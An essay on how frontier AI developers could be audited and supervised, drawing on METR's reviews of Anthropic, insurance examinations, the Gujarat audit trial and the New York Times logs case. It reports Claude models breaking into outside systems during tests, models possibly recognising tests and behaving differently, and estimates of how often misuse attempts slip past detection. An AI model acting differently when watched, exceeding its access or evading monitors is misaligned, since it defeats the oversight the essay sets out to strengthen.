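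Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

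The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk is low because a model can't do much harm, the developer needs a new argument for a more capable model, whereas good safeguards might carry over.

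Some examples in the internal report were missing from the public one, and they led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The reader could learn from the review only that the missing examples suggested weaker monitoring, whereas an insurance examiner in the same position could list each violation in a public report.

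The reviewers also weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their access is one reason to share that doubt, because a review of a company's own account can expose weak reasoning but will usually miss a fault that the company has missed. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic also acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test would produce reassuring results for everyone, including METR, however many documents the reviewers saw.

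This weakens a favorable review, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that before the review there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that reviewers correctly report low risk 95% of the time when it is low. If they would report a high risk as low only 10% of the time, a finding of low risk reduces the chance of high risk from 10% to about 1.2%. If they would miss a high risk 60% of the time, the finding reduces that chance only to about 6.6%. Nobody has measured the real figures, but an auditor could begin to do so by reviewing systems in which someone has planted a fault.

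### Access like an employee's

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

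According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic gave up any veto over their findings, but it can still require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

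METR published the first major result on November 5, from a study of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, using the company's data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

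Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because METR says the company redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of progress in algorithms. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same data might therefore have reached a different figure.

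Readers of Anthropic's public reports can miss information that is in its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The internal report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it concealed how close the estimate was to a doubling.

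METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was also mixed. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR would have had much less basis for questioning the company on this without access to the private report and other internal data.

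Preparing records for an outsider can also expose gaps before the outsider reads them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' real systems. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

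The company then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. One person reading the flagged transcripts at a minute each would need about 77 years of full-time work, so a team of six has to rely on automated searches. The team should at least reread a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared. It also has to check the list of transcripts for gaps, as an insurance examiner does with a data extract.

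### How much access an audit needs

Most early outside tests of language models used black-box access, in which the tester submits prompts and reads the answers. Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this leaves too much hidden. With white-box access, an auditor can also study the model's weights and internal activity, and can retrain it. Suppose a model refuses to help design a weapon. A black-box tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. An auditor who can retrain the model may be able to remove the refusals and test whether it has the knowledge.

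Casper and colleagues also recommended "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, data, code and internal test results that explain how the company built the model and uses it. This may be the most useful kind of access for a system already in use. METR needed staff interviews and company data to study the speed of Anthropic's research, which it could not have determined from the weights. These levels of access overlap with those for an insurer's claims model, but white-box access is more useful for a frontier model because the model may have abilities that no user has yet drawn out.

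Auditors with access to a model may still lack access to the software around it. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, made this point about AI agents, EconoTimes reports. A better harness, the software that connects a model to tools and tasks, can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an auditor who tests only the model may underestimate what the deployed agent can do. Solaiman also said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

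Later proposals grade audits by how much confidence they can justify, as well as by how much access auditors get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to trust much of what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper proposes the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

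METR's October review belongs at the bottom of such a scale at best, because it relied almost entirely on Anthropic's account. METR's work inside the company gave it better ways to check what it was told, but METR still depended on the company to show it the right records. Insurance examiners get some protection against deception by questioning people under oath and comparing a company's records with those of its customers.

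Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that the field is ready for audits in the usual sense. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that nobody has settled on methods for measuring that risk. She proposes that outside investigators form and test hypotheses, as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy what works, and other experts could judge how good the investigators are.

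Cotra is right about the largest risks. An insurance examiner can compare a denied claim with the policy, but no document sets an acceptable probability that a model will resist human control. Narrower claims are easier to audit because the auditor doesn't have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If a developer claims that its monitoring covers all internal use of a model, an auditor can compare the monitoring logs with the usage logs. If the developer recorded 2 million sessions in a month and monitored 1.9 million, the claim is false.

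### Reasons for limiting access

Anthropic's main reasons for withholding information are security and competition. In its October statement, it argues that some details could help malicious actors and that others, such as how it trains models and how much computing it uses, are commercially sensitive. It told METR that its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, because a method that speeds up one company's research could speed up a race among all of them, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in protecting its lead.

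Thieves may also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses. A small nonprofit holding a copy of a frontier model's weights would attract much more capable attackers.

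The best way to limit the risk of leaks is to let auditors work with the weights without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could run white-box tests remotely through a controlled interface or in a secure room at the company, with legal agreements against leaks. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, in which evaluators use company equipment in company offices, reduces the risk in a similar way. An evaluator could still remember a trade secret and later take a job with a competitor.

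Privacy matters most when auditors read real conversations. Users may have told a chatbot about an illness or a crime, and business customers may have pasted in confidential code. A developer can remove names and account numbers from transcripts before an auditor reads them, and can keep the most sensitive transcripts on its own machines. But removing too much detail can hide harm. If a model's advice was dangerous only because the user was pregnant, it would look harmless in a transcript that left out the pregnancy. Insurance examiners read complete medical files under a legal duty of confidentiality, and that approach is probably better for a small sample of serious cases.

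Trade secrets are harder, because the dispute is over what the auditor may publish. METR's current terms let it disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. This protects against a misleading report, but Anthropic still decides whether its own redactions are justified. A company could let an outside lawyer settle disputes over what belongs in each category. It could also show the unredacted report to a government body or a second evaluator, who would say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Neither option would be as open to the public as Cotra wants, but more than one outsider would have seen the evidence.

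### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Today the developer usually chooses its evaluator, negotiates the questions and decides how long the evaluator stays. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison overstates evaluators' independence, because a bank can't send its supervisor away or decide which of the supervisor's findings are too sensitive to release.

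Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

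METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever it sees. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, although it used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyze data. But an evaluator can also depend on a company for access, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

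A developer's control over the scope of an assessment may be a bigger problem than money or friendships. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, and it may have had a good reason. Still, a frontier developer can cancel part of an assessment after it begins, which an insurer can't do with an examination.

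### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on these choices comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to submit audits by private firms that the factories chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the state's regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 473 factories, 233 to the new arrangement and 240 to a control group, and followed them for two years.

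In the control group, factories kept hiring their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians later repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for one common air pollutant, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group, whom the factories didn't choose or pay, were 80% less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't. Even auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly in the treatment group. The factories in that group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst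 polluters.

The trial combined random assignment, the pay and the repeated measurements, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It does show that reputation and professional pride weren't enough to keep auditors honest when their clients could replace them.

Insurance departments already use part of this design. The commissioner picks the examiner and the insurer pays, so the insurer can't reward a lenient examiner with more work. The published reports don't show departments routinely sending a second team to repeat a sample of the first team's work. A department that hired outside examiners could learn a good deal from such a check.

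For frontier AI, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators at random. A second team could reread a fifth of the transcripts the first team judged and rerun some of its tests. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organizations have the skills. If only three were qualified and one had staff negotiating for jobs at the developer, the public body would have only two to choose from.

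Better incentives also have limits. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke, and the new rules gave them a reason to report what they measured. In October, METR doubted whether its methods would detect a higher risk at all, and changing who pays METR wouldn't improve those methods. It would help with claims that someone can already check, such as whether a company monitors all its agents or has fixed the faults an evaluator found.

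Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Even with that support, a developer could dismiss its evaluators, narrow their questions or decide what they may publish, unless governments took those decisions away from it by law.

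## How to run an examination of a frontier AI deployment

If a government gave examiners the power to demand records from a frontier AI developer, as state insurance departments can demand them from insurers, they could examine a widely used chatbot in much the same order that insurance examiners follow for a claims department. They would choose which conversations to cover, secure the logs, read a sample, review outcomes, rerun some cases and make the company fix what is wrong. No regulator appears to have done all of this for a frontier model. But news publishers suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have fought the company in court over the early steps, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published analyses that resemble some of the later ones.

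### Choosing the population

"All conversations in March" is an ambiguous population because people use a frontier model through a consumer app, an employer's account, or other companies' software that calls the model's API. The developer's staff and contractors use it too, sometimes with different safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example in its title. An examiner who sampled only customers' conversations would have missed any problem in those chats.

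Published usage studies often leave out whole groups of users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations or coding sessions. The data excluded business and API customers, and the coding sample covered only consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). An examiner should not accept those limits, though they may be reasonable for research, because a bank's customer service bot could be doing more damage than anything in the consumer app.

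The examiner also has to decide whether to count messages, sessions or people. For an agent, a session is usually a better unit than a message, since one task may take hundreds of steps. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people. In a random sample of sessions, someone with 50 sessions is 50 times as likely to appear as someone with one. Such a sample is fine for estimating how many sessions go wrong, but to estimate how many people were affected, the examiner should sample people.

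### Securing the logs

Chat logs can be deleted sooner than insurance claim records. Willison explains in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI normally deleted temporary chats and API outputs after 30 days, until a judge ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. If an examiner gave the 60 days' notice that insurers get, every temporary chat from before the notice would be gone when the examination began, so the examiner has to order the company to preserve its records first.

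The judge's May 2025 order came in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in late 2023. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how it used their articles, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026, finding that she had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes the ruling). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later logs would show little about what users received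 before the filter.

The publishers allege that OpenAI replaced millions of the selected conversations with others, apparently because it had deleted the originals. They also allege that it destroyed nearly all its API logs, MediaPost reports. In July they asked the court to punish the company for allegedly withholding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

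Replacing missing conversations would seriously weaken an examination. People probably delete distressing or embarrassing chats more often than recipe requests, so the substitutes could be tamer than the originals. Suppose an examiner selects 500 conversations, discovers that 40 are missing, and finds errors in 9 of the other 460. The error rate among the 500 is between 1.8%, if none of the missing conversations contained an error, and 9.8%, if all of them did. With 40 substitutes, the examiner would probably report about 2% without knowing how uncertain that figure was.

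### Protecting users' privacy

OpenAI fought the order for 20 million logs mainly on privacy grounds. OpenAI (2025) argued in its formal objection that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, which leaves fewer than 2,000 that might be relevant. Ten days earlier, OpenAI (2025) had offered in a letter to find the relevant ones itself, partly by searching for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles. Wang rejected that plan and Stein upheld the decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

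OpenAI's plan would have exposed far fewer people's conversations. But a search for matching words can miss an article that ChatGPT paraphrased, and the publishers could not have counted what the search missed. An examiner who lets a company pick out the relevant conversations also can't count the ones the company missed.

The publishers and OpenAI agreed on some protections that an examiner could copy. OpenAI would remove identifying information, and only the Times' lawyers and expert analysts would see the logs, under a protective order. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* thought there was almost no danger that anyone would reidentify users in this case. But the publishers complain that OpenAI blacked out links to their articles, which were part of what they were looking for.

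An examiner can also work on the developer's own computers, where software scans all the conversations and people read only a few hundred in full.

### Drawing random and targeted samples

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a week, and one in 10,000 is harmful. If an examiner reads 500 at random, there is about a 95% chance that none of them will be harmful.

A screening classifier, software that flags conversations likely to be harmful, can improve those odds. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 99,990 harmless ones.

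| Group | Conversations | Harmful | Harmful conversations expected in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Flagged | 100,890 | 900 | 4.5 |
| Not flagged | 9,899,110 | 100 | 0.005 |

Only about 0.9% of the flagged conversations are harmful, even though the classifier sounds accurate. Still, the examiner now has a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation by reading 500 flagged ones. The developer could raise the threshold to flag fewer harmless conversations, but the classifier would then miss more harmful ones.

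The examiner must also read some conversations that the classifier didn't flag, because the flagged ones can't show how many harmful conversations it missed. The examiner might estimate from the flagged sample that 900 flagged conversations are harmful. That same sample would fit a total of 1,000 harmful conversations if the classifier catches 90% of them, or about 2,900 if it catches only 31%.

Anthropic found large gaps of this kind in its own classifiers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the classifiers' flags with a Claude model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, but only 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Some unflagged conversations may have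 been acceptable, and the model's ratings could be wrong, so these percentages aren't exact measures of what the classifiers caught.

A random sample of 500 unflagged conversations is good for finding common harms that the classifier wasn't designed to detect. If the chatbot gives bad advice about drug interactions in 2% of all conversations, the examiner should find about ten cases. But the sample is nearly useless for checking whether the classifier catches 90% of the rare harm, because even if all 500 conversations are harmless, up to about 0.6% of unflagged conversations, or some 59,000, could be harmful.

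To check the rare harm, the examiner needs a much larger sample and a different AI model to read it. A million unflagged conversations would include about ten of the harmful ones, and people could read whatever the second model flagged. This may be affordable, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one analysis of 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. But if both models miss the same kind of harmful conversation, a larger sample won't reveal it, so the human readers should also read some conversations that neither model flagged.

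### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's October 2025 figures on mental health show that some important conversations are rare but can still involve many people. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column uses the figure of 800 million weekly users from *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025).

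| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate people a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The two suicide percentages also measure slightly different things, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs for users but also counted implicit signs, and suicidal thoughts without a plan, for messages. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in one message in 10,000, which makes them as rare as the harm in the example above. An examiner who read 500 random messages would probably find none, even though the number of users concerned could equal the population of a large city.

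These estimates cover how often users show signs of distress, but not how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real use, depending on the subject, but it didn't publish the rates before and after. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent had one such conversation a week, a 7% rate would mean 84,000 bad responses a week, and a 0.35% rate would mean 4,200. An examiner should demand both rates and the number of conversations used to calculate them.

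OpenAI also reported that the updated model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the other 9% is not an error rate for ordinary use. The company warned that its estimates of how common these conversations are may change substantially as its methods improve.

### Judging conversations against a written standard

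An insurance examiner compares a denial with the policy. For a chatbot, someone has to write an equivalent standard before anyone reviews the conversations. OpenAI uses guides it calls taxonomies, which describe sensitive conversations and the responses it does and doesn't want. An examiner needs a similar guide with a clear test for an error. For example, a response might fail if a user has expressed an intention to die and the model doesn't direct them to human help. The reviewer also needs to see the earlier messages, because a cheerful reply that looks harmless on its own may be terrible given what the user wrote an hour before.

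Even with written guides, experts often disagree. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. If two reviewers agree 74% of the time and make independent errors at the same rate, each is wrong about 15% of the time. In the sample of 500 flagged conversations, where only four or five are harmful, one reviewer would wrongly mark about 76 harmless ones as harmful. A majority vote of three reviewers would reduce that to about 31, still far more than the number of real cases.

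Reviewers will probably disagree less often than OpenAI's clinicians did, because those clinicians judged unusually difficult cases. An examiner should still test the standard on 50 conversations first and narrow it until reviewers rarely disagree. A narrow standard will miss some bad responses, but a developer will find it harder to dismiss the errors it catches.

AI reviewers need similar care. Anthropic warned its research partners that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The results then overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic advises including a "nothing notable" option, and this advice applies equally well to forms for human reviewers.

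### Reviewing outcomes and usage patterns

Complaints, account bans and reports from doctors or police can point to faults that a random sample misses. As with insurers, changes in these counts are easier to interpret than the totals. If reports of dangerous medical advice rise from 3 to 9 per million conversations in the week after an update, the examiner should compare conversations from before and after the update. Many people never report a wrong answer because they believe it, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

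An examiner can see some misuse only by comparing many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues found a network of accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but they were part of a coordinated spam operation, and the company banned the accounts.

Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is a tool that analyzes conversations without people reading them. One Claude model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. The software groups similar summaries, drops groups that contain too few people, and has a second model describe each remaining group. A third model then removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the tool assigned 94% to the right category.

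This kind of analysis could help an examiner decide where to look, but it can't replace reading the conversations. In the 2026 pilot, the outside researchers received only descriptions and counts. Anthropic acknowledged that classification errors were "hard to catch" because nobody could read the conversations behind them. It withdrew one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories. It also withheld or edited groups covering 3% to 4% of conversations in each study, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards. Those groups may be the ones an examiner most needs, even though a researcher can work without them.

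The tool also can't establish that a behavior never happens, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, it drops small groups of conversations, which removes the unusual ones.

Researchers disagree about how well the tool protects privacy. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and couldn't, though it linked one group to a popular open source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that a local copy of the system could leak private facts from synthetic medical chats, and they argue that only formal mathematical guarantees would be enough.

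For safety investigations, Anthropic's own staff switch off the minimum group sizes and the privacy audit, trace results to accounts, and let a few authorized employees read the flagged conversations. An outside examiner who received only the filtered results would have much weaker tools for finding the same problems. It would be better to let the examiner see what those staff see, under the same access controls.

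### Replaying cases and requiring correction

As with an insurer's generative model, an examiner needs to run the same conversation many times. Suppose an examiner finds a harmful reply from March and reruns the conversation 200 times on the March version. If 16 of the replies (8%) are harmful, and users have about 40,000 similar conversations a week, the model would give roughly 3,200 harmful replies a week. The examiner then runs the current version 200 times and gets no harmful replies. This is a real improvement, but the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or 600 harmful replies a week.

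Replaying a chatbot conversation requires the same kinds of records as rerunning a claim, plus the chatbot's filters, its tools and anything it had stored about the user. In a long conversation, the examiner can keep the logged messages and regenerate only the last reply. This tests how the model responds at that point, but not whether it would lead another user to the same point. Agents are harder to replay because the examiner needs a copy of the files and websites as they were during the original run, and the agent must not send real emails or payments a second time.

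If the fault is real, the developer should search all its logs for the same pattern, fix the cause and have the examiner draw a new sample. The examiner should judge old and new conversations by the same version of the standard. Otherwise, a drop in reported errors could come partly from a change in the definition. OpenAI, for example, says its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

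Compensating users is often harder than fixing the model. An insurer can pay a wrongly denied claim with interest. An AI developer can warn a user that its model recommended a dangerous drug dose, if it can still contact them, but it can't easily put a price on the harm caused when its model encourages a user's delusion for months.

### Where the comparison with insurance breaks down

The biggest difference from insurance is that frontier AI has no agreed definition of a violation. Legislatures write claims laws, and an insurance policy is a contract that the customer can enforce. Chatbot developers mostly set their own standards. If OpenAI follows its taxonomy perfectly, an examiner can conclude that the company does what it intended, but not that the taxonomy is good enough. Measured against its own standard, a strict developer could even have a higher error rate than a careless competitor.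 Until a legislature or regulator sets common rules, examiners can compare companies only on narrow duties that most people accept, such as not helping a user plan a murder.

Agents make it harder to decide what counts as one error. An agent might read a customer list, save a copy and upload a folder to a public website. Each step could look routine, though together they expose thousands of people. Longer tasks are also more likely to include a harmful step. If one step in 10,000 is harmful, about 18% of 2,000-step tasks will contain at least one. An examiner therefore has to read whole tasks, which may take hours each, or rely on software summaries and risk missing a harmful step.

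When a developer uses its own AI internally, there may be no outside customer to complain. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's production software. A subtle fault in that code could affect later models and everyone who uses them. Examiners would have to treat internal agents as a separate population and find substitutes for complaints, such as code changes that human reviewers rejected or alerts from internal monitoring.

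Insurance examination methods are least suited to rare catastrophes. An examiner can tolerate a few late payments in a hundred claims, but no rate of helping someone cause a pandemic is acceptable. Such help may also never have been given, so an examiner who read every log might find nothing. The examiner has to test the safeguards instead, for example by submitting 100 mock attempts and counting how many the developer detects. If the developer detects 97, someone who can make 50 independent attempts still has about a 78% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer bans the person at the first detection, the chance falls to about 3%. The examiner should therefore also test how quickly the developer acts on an alert and whether a banned user can open another account.

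Models may also behave differently when they are tested, so a clean replay is weaker evidence than a clean record of real use.

### The case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills, who writes for the research organization GovAI, argues that governments should supervise frontier developers much as they supervise banks. He describes supervision as the power to gather private information combined with discretion over how to respond to it. Supervisors would read internal documents, attend meetings and interview staff. A law would forbid companies to train models above some threshold of computing power unless they accepted supervision. At first, supervisors might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

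The main advantage of supervision is that governments could learn about a technology before writing detailed rules for it. Supervisors could also follow how a company uses a model internally, long before any customer could complain. An insurance examination usually covers a past period and ends with a report, whereas a bank supervisor may stay in contact with the bank all year. The banking approach seems better suited to a developer that changes its models every few months, with insurance-style file reviews as one of the supervisor's tools.

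Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can reach the goal, the goal outweighs the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could actually succeed. Wills argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the easiest to dispute, because governments have barely tried the alternatives.

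*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Insurance departments similarly examine a company and not just one of its products. A law that covers the developer could apply to its internal agents even if it never sells them.

It also matters who can start an examination. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not done so. The trust may have good reasons, but an examiner with the legal power to start an examination wouldn't have to wait for the trust to act.

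### Objections and alternatives

Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, especially when those companies pay much more. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that the industry already has extensive influence over US discussions of AI regulation. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, adds that officials' limited knowledge of new technologies makes it easier for companies to shape the rules in their favor. Governments could rotate staff, make them wait before taking industry jobs, and examine the same issue at several developers at once. These measures would not close the gap in knowledge, so a supervisor who depends on a company to explain its own model could still become too deferential, even with no interest in working there.

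Discretion is also more dangerous without agreed standards. When an insurance examiner finds a violation, the insurer can dispute it by pointing to the statute. A developer whose release is delayed because a supervisor is "concerned" has much less basis for a challenge. Officials could use the same power to punish a company for its politics, or expand a mandate about catastrophic risk to cover chatbot answers they dislike. Supervisors should have to give written reasons, and developers should be able to appeal quickly to a court, even though this would slow supervisors down in an emergency.

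Examinations also raise the question of whether a government should read people's conversations with AI at all. Insurance claims contain private facts, but chat logs may also include political opinions, confessions and plans that someone never carried out. In the New York Times case, the logs went to private lawyers who had little use for anyone's secrets, but a government might have many uses for them. The law would need to bar supervisors from passing conversations to the police or immigration authorities, with narrow exceptions. A later legislature could still remove that protection, so supervisors should keep only their findings and leave the conversations with the developer.

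Other proposals would give private bodies more of the work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers seek certification from private organizations that the government authorizes and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private certifiers could probably pay staff more and adapt faster than a government could. But if developers could pick their certifier, they would have the same reason as Gujarat's factories to prefer a lenient one, and injured people could no longer expose its mistakes through those lawsuits.

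*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also considers regulatory markets, along with registration of frontier models and autonomous agents. Registration is less ambitious than supervision, but an examiner would need something like it. Without a list of the models and agents in use, including those used inside the company, outsiders can't tell whether the logs they receive are complete.
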